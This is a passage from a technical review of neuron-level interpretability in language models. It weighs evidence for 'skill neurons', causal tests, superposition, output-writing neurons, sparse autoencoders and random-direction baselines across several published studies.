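The score estimates how much a neuron's current activation adds to the probability of the correct option, counting only the four options. This avoids a problem with measuring probability over the whole vocabulary, which selects neurons that mostly affect whether the model answers with one of the letters at all. When Li and colleagues boosted neurons chosen by an earlier method of that kind, the correct option's probability rose by an average of 139%, but the wrong options' rose by 106%. When they suppressed those neurons, all four options lost probability on 272 of 300 questions.

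To test the neurons, they doubled the activations of good ones and set bad ones to zero, or did the reverse, changing 100 neurons in total. They had found the neurons with only five questions per task. Converted from relative changes into accuracies, the results for Llama2-7B are as follows (in percent, with 25 expected from guessing):

| Task | Unchanged | Boosted | Impaired | Impaired with shared neurons |
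|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types of name | 60 | 75 | 28 | 34 |
| Types of phrase | 43 | 46 | 28 | 29 |
| Sentiment | 56 | 70 | 19 | 30 |
| Common sense | 56 | 61 | 28 | 38 |

Changing 100 random neurons or the 100 most active ones made almost no difference, so the effects depend on which neurons are changed.

The last column comes from 100 neurons that the method selected for more than one task. They cause much of the loss in accuracy on all four tasks, and in Baichuan 2-7B, another of the models, they reduce accuracy by 53% on average, compared with 54% for the neurons chosen for each task. The sentiment and phrase-type tasks have little in common except their multiple-choice format, so many of these neurons probably help the model to read options and answer with a letter. Accuracy near 25% fits that explanation, since a model that could no longer match letters to options would be guessing.

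Li and colleagues found more specific neurons after excluding the shared ones. Boosting one set of sentiment neurons raised accuracy on sentiment by 11% and lowered it on common sense by 12%. Boosting a set of common-sense neurons raised accuracy on common sense by 11% and lowered it on sentiment by 18%. Damage to a general ability couldn't produce this pattern, because it would change accuracy on both tasks in the same direction.

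They also conclude that good and bad neurons work best in combination, but the evidence for this is weaker. They tried mixtures from all good to all bad in steps of 10% and reported the best result on the test questions. Since the mixtures included 100 good neurons alone and 100 bad neurons alone, the best mixture could hardly do worse than either. Picking the best result this way probably also inflates the method's lead over earlier methods, which used only good neurons.

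### Nearly every neuron has an effect

Zhao and colleagues still need these tests, even though a neuron gradient already measures a causal effect, because nearly every neuron affects the answer. When they added up the sizes of the gradients from largest to smallest, the total kept growing until they had included all the neurons.

Anyone who knows the right answer can use almost any neurons to make it more probable. If gᵢ is the gradient of neuron i for the correct token, one raises the neuron by δ when gᵢ is positive and lowers it by δ when gᵢ is negative. For small shifts, the probability then changes by about

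Δp ≈ δ × Σᵢ |gᵢ|

which can't be negative. Zhao and colleagues did this with randomly chosen neurons on factual prompts, and the effect grew as they added more. Picking the neurons with the largest gradients makes it grow faster, but these would move the answer most whether or not they held the fact. Causal influence of this kind is no evidence of a skill, because the experimenter supplies the answer through the choice of directions.

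"Bad" neurons are equally unsurprising. Any neuron that affects a multiple-choice answer must favour some options over others, so on a given question many will favour a wrong option over the correct one. A neuron does need explaining if it consistently helps, or consistently hinders, across many questions with different correct letters.

Even tests on whole groups need a baseline for this reason. Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between their communities while keeping them in the same layers, and the shuffled groups still passed the causal tests on 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones. The same experiment compared ways of finding communities. Using gradients alone gave 6.3%, and using the sizes of activations alone gave 2.7%, no better than shuffling. The product of the two did best, which makes sense if a neuron matters when it is both active and able to influence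 the answer. (Wang and colleagues' probes use activations differently, by asking whether they predict a label, so this isn't a verdict on them.)

A fair causal test of voting neurons has to fix the direction of every change before anyone looks at the answer. The Polar-Probe already supplies a direction in the form of each neuron's usual polarity u, which is +1 or −1. Since NeurGrad's polarity refers to moving the activation away from zero, one could apply the same rule on every new question:

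new activation = (1 + λu) × a

With λ = 1, this doubles the activations of neurons that usually support the correct answer and sets the activations of those that usually oppose it to zero, which is how Li and colleagues boost a model. Changing neurons with consistent polarity in this way should improve the answers, while changing a neuron whose polarity varies at random should help about as often as it hurts.

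### A test for the paraphrase neurons

An ordinary ablation study would be useless for testing whether Llama2-7B uses the 16 neurons whose vote answers 82% of the paraphrase questions correctly, because the model's own answers are right only 52% of the time and can hardly get worse. For a similar reason, Li and colleagues avoided tasks that their models couldn't do. A fall in accuracy is therefore least informative on the tasks where the vote has its largest lead over the model.

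The difference between the logits of "yes" and "no" would still work as a measure, since it can change even if the answer doesn't. With the rule above and λ = 1, it should rise for pairs that match and fall for pairs that don't. If it rises for both, changing the neurons just makes "yes" more likely in general. The changes should also be larger than those for random neurons from the same layers with similar activations and gradients of similar size. Without that matching, the 16 neurons might produce larger changes only because they have more influence on the model's output in general.

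Another check is to make the same change to the neurons during an unrelated task with the same answer words. If the change also makes the model more decisive about whether a film review is favourable, the neurons probably carry the choice between "yes" and "no". If it affects only paraphrases, that is evidence that the neurons carry something more specific. The shared neurons that Li and colleagues found show how easily one could miss this difference by testing a single task.

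Patching could then distinguish neurons that represent sameness of meaning from neurons that carry the answer word. A researcher could record the 16 activations on a matching pair, when "yes" stands for the same meaning, and copy them into a prompt with a non-matching pair and reversed instructions, so that "no" stands for the same meaning. The first kind of neuron should push the answer towards "no", and the second should push it towards "yes". Because the six neurons after "an" were replaceable one at a time, the researcher should patch the 16 together as well as separately.

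This would work only if the model could follow the reversed instructions, and Llama2-7B can barely follow the normal ones. Llama2-70B would be a better model to test, because its own answers to the paraphrase questions are much more accurate.

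## Whether a single neuron is the right unit

A causal test can show that a model uses a neuron, but not that the neuron can be interpreted on its own. A layer's activations are a list of numbers, one per neuron, and the model may store a fact about the text as a pattern across many of them. Someone who probes one neuron at a time could miss the pattern or mistake part of it for the whole.

A feature is a property of the text, such as being in French. Many researchers assume that each feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed weighted sum of the activations. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0.

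One reason to expect this special case to be common is that the function f in the feed-forward block acts on each neuron separately, so two features that share a neuron can interfere with each other. No such function acts on the coordinates of a layer's output vector, so one could rotate all those vectors, adjust the matrices that read and write them, and get almost the same model. The argument therefore doesn't apply to the BERT coordinates that Antverg and Belinkov studied.

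### Several meanings in one neuron

Text has far more features than a layer has neurons. A model can still represent them by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Some neurons must then respond to several unrelated features.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for this in Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They took 21 two-word phrases, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from the separate words. For each phrase, they compared texts ending in the whole phrase with texts ending in a pair that shared only one of its words. Many single neurons separated the two groups of texts almost perfectly.

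The same neurons also respond to a wide variety of other phrases in ordinary text. One neuron in the smallest model responds to "prime factors" and to "International Coven", presumably the start of "Covenant". But in ten billion tokens of text, 16 of its top 20 activations came from German words beginning with "Schönhe", so a researcher who looked only at those would have called it a German neuron.

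Several neurons that each respond to many phrases can still identify one phrase together. Suppose there are 100,000 phrases, and three neurons each respond to "social security" and to 1,000 others chosen at random. If one neuron is active, the phrase could be any of 1,001. But the chance that any other given phrase activates all three is 0.01³, or one in a million, so the expected number of other phrases that do is about 0.1. Gurnee and colleagues found three real neurons like this in one layer. The sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else they observed. Phrases suit this arrangement because only one can end at a given word, so two phrases never need the same neurons at once.

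This limits what we can conclude from a skill neuron. PAWS contains only paraphrase questions, so a neuron could classify them perfectly and still respond to thousands of unrelated things in other text, as the phrase neurons did.

### From one neuron to a thousand

Gurnee and colleagues' main tool was a linear probe that may use at most k neurons. Choosing them is hard because a layer of the smallest model has 2,048 neurons, which makes about 1.4 billion possible sets of three. For small k, they used an algorithm that provably finds the best set among neurons that pass an initial filter. For larger k, they started with many neurons and repeatedly dropped those with the smallest weights. Using provably best sets avoids much of the problem that Antverg and Belinkov raised, because a low score is less likely to result from a bad ranking.

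If a probe on one neuron does as well as a probe on 256, the model probably has a neuron for that feature. If the score keeps rising as the probe uses more neurons, the feature may be in superposition, or it may be a combination of simpler features. For example, a model could recognise living female footballers with one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for football. A probe on any one of these neurons would not do well, even though each neuron has a clear meaning.

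The results varied a lot between features. Probes needed fewer neurons in larger models to identify programming languages and facts about people, but about as many as in small models to identify parts of speech. The extreme case was telling true factual statements from false ones, where probes with few neurons did badly and accuracy kept improving until it reached 90% at about 1,024 neurons. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that even this probe detected endings to which the model gave a low probability, rather than falsehood.

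At the other extreme, Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons that are active on French text and almost nowhere else. Setting one of them to zero in the 70-million-parameter model raised the prediction error on French by an average of 8% and left other languages nearly unaffected. In the largest model, the same test raised the error by only 0.2%, perhaps because other neurons have a similar function. The French neuron also responds to French names in other languages, and they point out that a rare second meaning is hard to rule out. Still, it is one of the best examples we have of a one-feature neuron in a language model.

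### Neurons that write the output

A neuron can also have a clear role that has little to do with the meaning of the input. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, studied what neurons write. They multiplied each neuron's writing vector by the unembedding matrix, which gives its direct effect on the logit of every token in the vocabulary. Several kinds of neuron stood out:

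| Kind | Effect of raising the activation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Raises the logits of a related set of tokens | Years from 1700 to 2050 |
| Suppression | Lowers the logits of a related set | Tokens with an opening bracket |
| Partition | Raises one part of the vocabulary and lowers the other | Tokens with and without a leading space |
| Entropy | Makes the model less certain but barely changes the ranking | One neuron in the last layer |

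Prediction neurons become common after about the middle of the model, and suppression neurons outnumber them in the last layers.

These neurons could easily dominate a probe for answer tokens. A neuron that promotes "yes" whenever the model is about to answer "yes" would predict the correct label as often as the model does.

A probe could also use a suppression neuron. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that these neurons are more active when the next token is one of those they suppress, presumably because the model already assigns it a high probability. A threshold probe would therefore take a high activation as evidence for "yes", although the neuron is making "yes" less probable. Partition neurons matter only if they put the answer tokens in different groups. A neuron that separates tokens by whether they have a leading space doesn't distinguish "yes" from "no" if both have one.

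The entropy neuron has a stranger effect on gradient votes. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final vector by a number s that grows with the vector's size. If the logits of "yes" and "no" would differ by D without this division, they differ by D/s with it. The entropy neuron writes a large vector that has little direct effect on the differences between logits, so raising its activation mainly raises s. This shrinks the difference between "yes" and "no" whichever is ahead, and when there are only two answers, the leading one always becomes less probable.

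Such a neuron is an exception to the rule that last-layer neurons push towards the same answer on nearly every question. As long as its activation keeps the same sign, its polarity is negative for whichever answer the model prefers. A Polar-Probe that learned to read it in reverse would reproduce the model's own answers exactly. These neurons could therefore explain Zhao and colleagues' score on film reviews but not the one on paraphrases. (Nobody has tested such a vote, and Gurnee and colleagues found cases in which raising the neuron made the model more certain.)

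Ackermann and Ohmer found most skill neurons in the upper layers, as one would expect if many of them write the output. But information about meaning may also be easiest to read there. One multiplication per neuron would help to tell these apart:

direct effect = vᵢ · (u(yes) − u(no))

Here vᵢ is the neuron's writing vector and u(t) is token t's column in the unembedding matrix. If the voting neurons have much larger effects than other neurons in the same layers, many of them are probably output neurons.

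### Many neurons for "-ing"

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested whether output neurons work better in groups. They collected 24-token texts, half of which continued with "-ing". They took 32 of the most active prediction and suppression neurons for this ending and trained linear probes to predict it, first from each neuron alone and then from groups of the best ones.

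Probes on every group of neurons were more accurate than any probe on a single neuron. The best single-neuron probes used suppression neurons and were about as accurate as the model itself. Probes on groups of prediction neurons were more accurate than the model.

The comparison with the model favours the probe, because the model selects from tens of thousands of tokens, whereas the probe only classifies whether "-ing" comes next. If "-ing" does come next, a model that gave it a probability of 30% and another token 35% counts as wrong, even though 30% may be far more than it gives "-ing" in most texts. A fairer baseline would predict "-ing" whenever the model's probability for it exceeds a cut-off.

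The advantage of groups over single neurons doesn't have this problem, but it has two possible causes. Each neuron may have other meanings that cancel out in the group, as in the "social security" example. Or each may be a noisy estimate of the same thing, so that combining them averages out the errors. Lad and colleagues favour the second explanation, which they call ensembling. If they are right, each neuron has a sensible description but is unreliable, whereas under the first explanation, superposition, describing each neuron separately would be a mistake. Looking at the errors could help decide between the two, since a neuron with a second meaning should give false alarms on a recognisable kind of text.

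### The case for single neurons

In their 2024 study of GPT-2, Gurnee and colleagues compared five copies of the model trained from different random starting points and found that only 1% to 5% of neurons had close counterparts in the other copies. They took this as evidence that neurons are the wrong unit for studying most of what a model does. It isn't strong evidence, though, because a neuron could have a clear role in one copy even if the same work is divided differently among neurons in another.

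Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, make the best case for treating neurons as the right unit. They asked how many units it takes to explain how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs. For example, after "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". They measured this preference, m, as the difference between the two verbs' logits.

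Their method, RelP, gives each neuron the score

score = (a − a′) × dm/da

where a is the neuron's activation on the sentence and a′ its activation on a version with "secretary". They compute the derivative in a simplified copy of the model that holds some quantities, such as the attention weights, fixed at their values for that sentence. A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the change in the sentence and also influences the verb. Zhao and colleagues' gradient measures influence alone, so RelP comes closer to measuring whether the model uses what a neuron encodes.

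They kept the neurons with the highest scores, set all others to their average activations, and calculated

faithfulness = (m with the chosen neurons − m with none) / (m with all − m with none)

A value of 1 means that the chosen neurons account for the whole preference. About 200 were nearly enough, out of roughly 459,000 in the model. Removing those 200 and keeping the rest also removed nearly all of the preference. (They count a neuron again at each word position, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower.)

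With an older scoring method, Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times as many coordinates of the blocks' outputs as neurons. This is a good reason not to apply findings about coordinates to neurons. They also compared neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders, the learned collections that Heap and colleagues tested on random networks. These features did slightly better with the older scoring method, but RelP closed the gap. Results from two of Google's Gemma models were similar.

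In another experiment, the instruction-tuned version of the model answered questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Rescaling a single neuron in layer 23 changed the top answer from the capital to the state (for instance, from "Austin" to "Texas") on most of the 50 questions. Huang and colleagues had found no single neuron in GPT-2 XL with a comparable effect on their tasks.

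None of this shows that each neuron has one meaning. One neuron in the verb circuit activates positively on the English word "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Gated neurons can have negative activations, so Arora and colleagues describe the two signs separately. Superposition is compatible with a short list of neurons for each behaviour, provided that the lists for different behaviours overlap. Similarly, the six interchangeable neurons behind the word "an" explain a behaviour together, but no single one is necessary.

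### Learned features as the alternative

If neurons mix several meanings, a sparse autoencoder might separate them. It computes its features from a vector x of the model's internal values as

features = g(W(x − c) + d)

where training sets W, c and d so that few features are active at once and x can still be rebuilt from them. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) compared 100 random features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with 100 random neurons. The features were significantly easier to interpret, and an automatic rating also found them more specific. This is good evidence about typical neurons. It tells us less about skill neurons, which researchers select from hundreds of thousands precisely because they are unusual.

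Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025) tested whether such features make better probes, using 113 yes/no datasets and mainly Gemma-2-9B. Some probes read 16 or 128 selected features, while others, including ordinary logistic regression, read the model's whole vector at the last token.

When many methods are compared on many datasets, some feature probes will score best by chance. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore used validation data to choose the best method for each dataset, once with feature probes among the candidates and once without. Including feature probes slightly lowered the average test score. They also didn't help when training data were scarce or unbalanced, and they did worse than logistic regression when some labels were wrong or the test texts came from a different source. Feature probes beat the whole-vector methods on only 2.2% of individual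 datasets.

Single features had the same weaknesses as single neurons. One detected the phrase "living room" with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its score fell to 0.64 on French translations because it responded to the English words. Another feature distinguished ChatGPT text from human text with a score of 0.82, but it mostly responded to punctuation, and the ChatGPT texts in that dataset were more likely to end with a full stop.

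On a grammar test where about a quarter of the labels appeared to be wrong, a single feature did better than larger probes on the mislabelled sentences. This may not be evidence in favour of single features, because the right answer on those sentences is the opposite of the label, so a probe that follows the labels less closely automatically does better on them. Over all the sentences, the feature was about as accurate as the larger probes, so it must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones.

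These experiments compared features with whole vectors, not with neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) makes the missing comparison for transcoders, a related kind of network trained to imitate a feed-forward block. It finds that many transcoder features are essentially single neurons, and that only these features reappear after retraining from a different random start. If that holds widely, some of the success of learned features is due to individual neurons.

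The right unit could also be a group of neurons. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) finds groups that activate together, without using labels. These groups were about as interpretable as sparse autoencoder features and better for steering a model's output.

Some properties may also not correspond to a single direction at all. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) argues that models represent some concepts as curved shapes, which autoencoders break into many overlapping pieces. For example, if a model stored the hour as a position on a clock face and a neuron encoded only the height of that position, a probe on that neuron could read the height accurately but couldn't distinguish 2 o'clock from 10 o'clock.

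### Neurons against random directions

A probe on a single neuron should score higher than both guessing and a random direction in the same layer. Researchers should also compare its score with those of a learned feature and a probe on the whole layer.

Gurnee and colleagues ran the random-direction control on their two-word phrases in 2023. They multiplied a layer's activations by a random matrix, which mixes all the neurons, and selected the best 50 mixtures the same way as the best 50 neurons. The neurons predicted the phrases better than the mixtures did, so even neurons with many meanings were not arbitrary directions.

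Zhao and colleagues' votes could face the same test. For a direction with weights rᵢ, the value and the gradient are

b = Σ rᵢaᵢ and dp/db = Σ rᵢ × (dp/daᵢ)

if the squares of the weights add up to 1. The sign of b would replace the sign of the activation in NeurGrad. For a fair comparison, there should be as many random directions to choose from as neurons. If 16 random directions also got 82% on paraphrases, the result would be about the layer as a whole, and it would make little sense to say that particular neurons represent the skill.

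The possible outcomes are easier to compare with some invented accuracies for a yes/no task:

| Best neuron | Best random direction | Whole layer | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 82% | One neuron carries most of the information |
| 80% | 79% | 82% | The information is everywhere, and the neuron isn't special |
| 60% | 60% | 82% | The information is spread over many neurons |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | A linear probe can't find much in this layer |

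Only the first row favours the single neuron, and it doesn't refute superposition, because the phrase neurons also did very well on narrow data. To support the claim that the neuron has one meaning, researchers would have to test it on varied text, as they did with the French neuron. To rule out that it is an output neuron, they would have to change the answer words or look at what the neuron writes.

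If no single-neuron probe can detect a property but a probe on the whole layer can, that is evidence that no neuron is dedicated to the property. It doesn't show whether the model uses superposition, a combination of neurons that each have a clear meaning, or a curved shape in the layer's activations. A learned feature that detects the property when no single neuron does would be evidence for a direction shared between neurons.

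The results on factual truth suggest that the choice of unit depends heavily on the task. Gurnee and colleagues needed about 1,024 neurons in Pythia models to separate true from false statements with 90% accuracy, while Zhao and colleagues' vote reached 80% accuracy on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, using one neuron in Llama2-7B. The studies differ in models, data and measurements, as well as in task. Llama2-7B had to give a verdict on each claim, which favours gathering the relevant information into a choice between a few answer tokens, where a single neuron can reflect it. The Pythia models processed statements without having to judge them. The FEVER neuron can't simply be copying the verdict, since it is 12 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers. But its signal may still depend on the request for a verdict, which researchers could check by measuring its activation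 while Llama2-7B processes the same claims as ordinary text.
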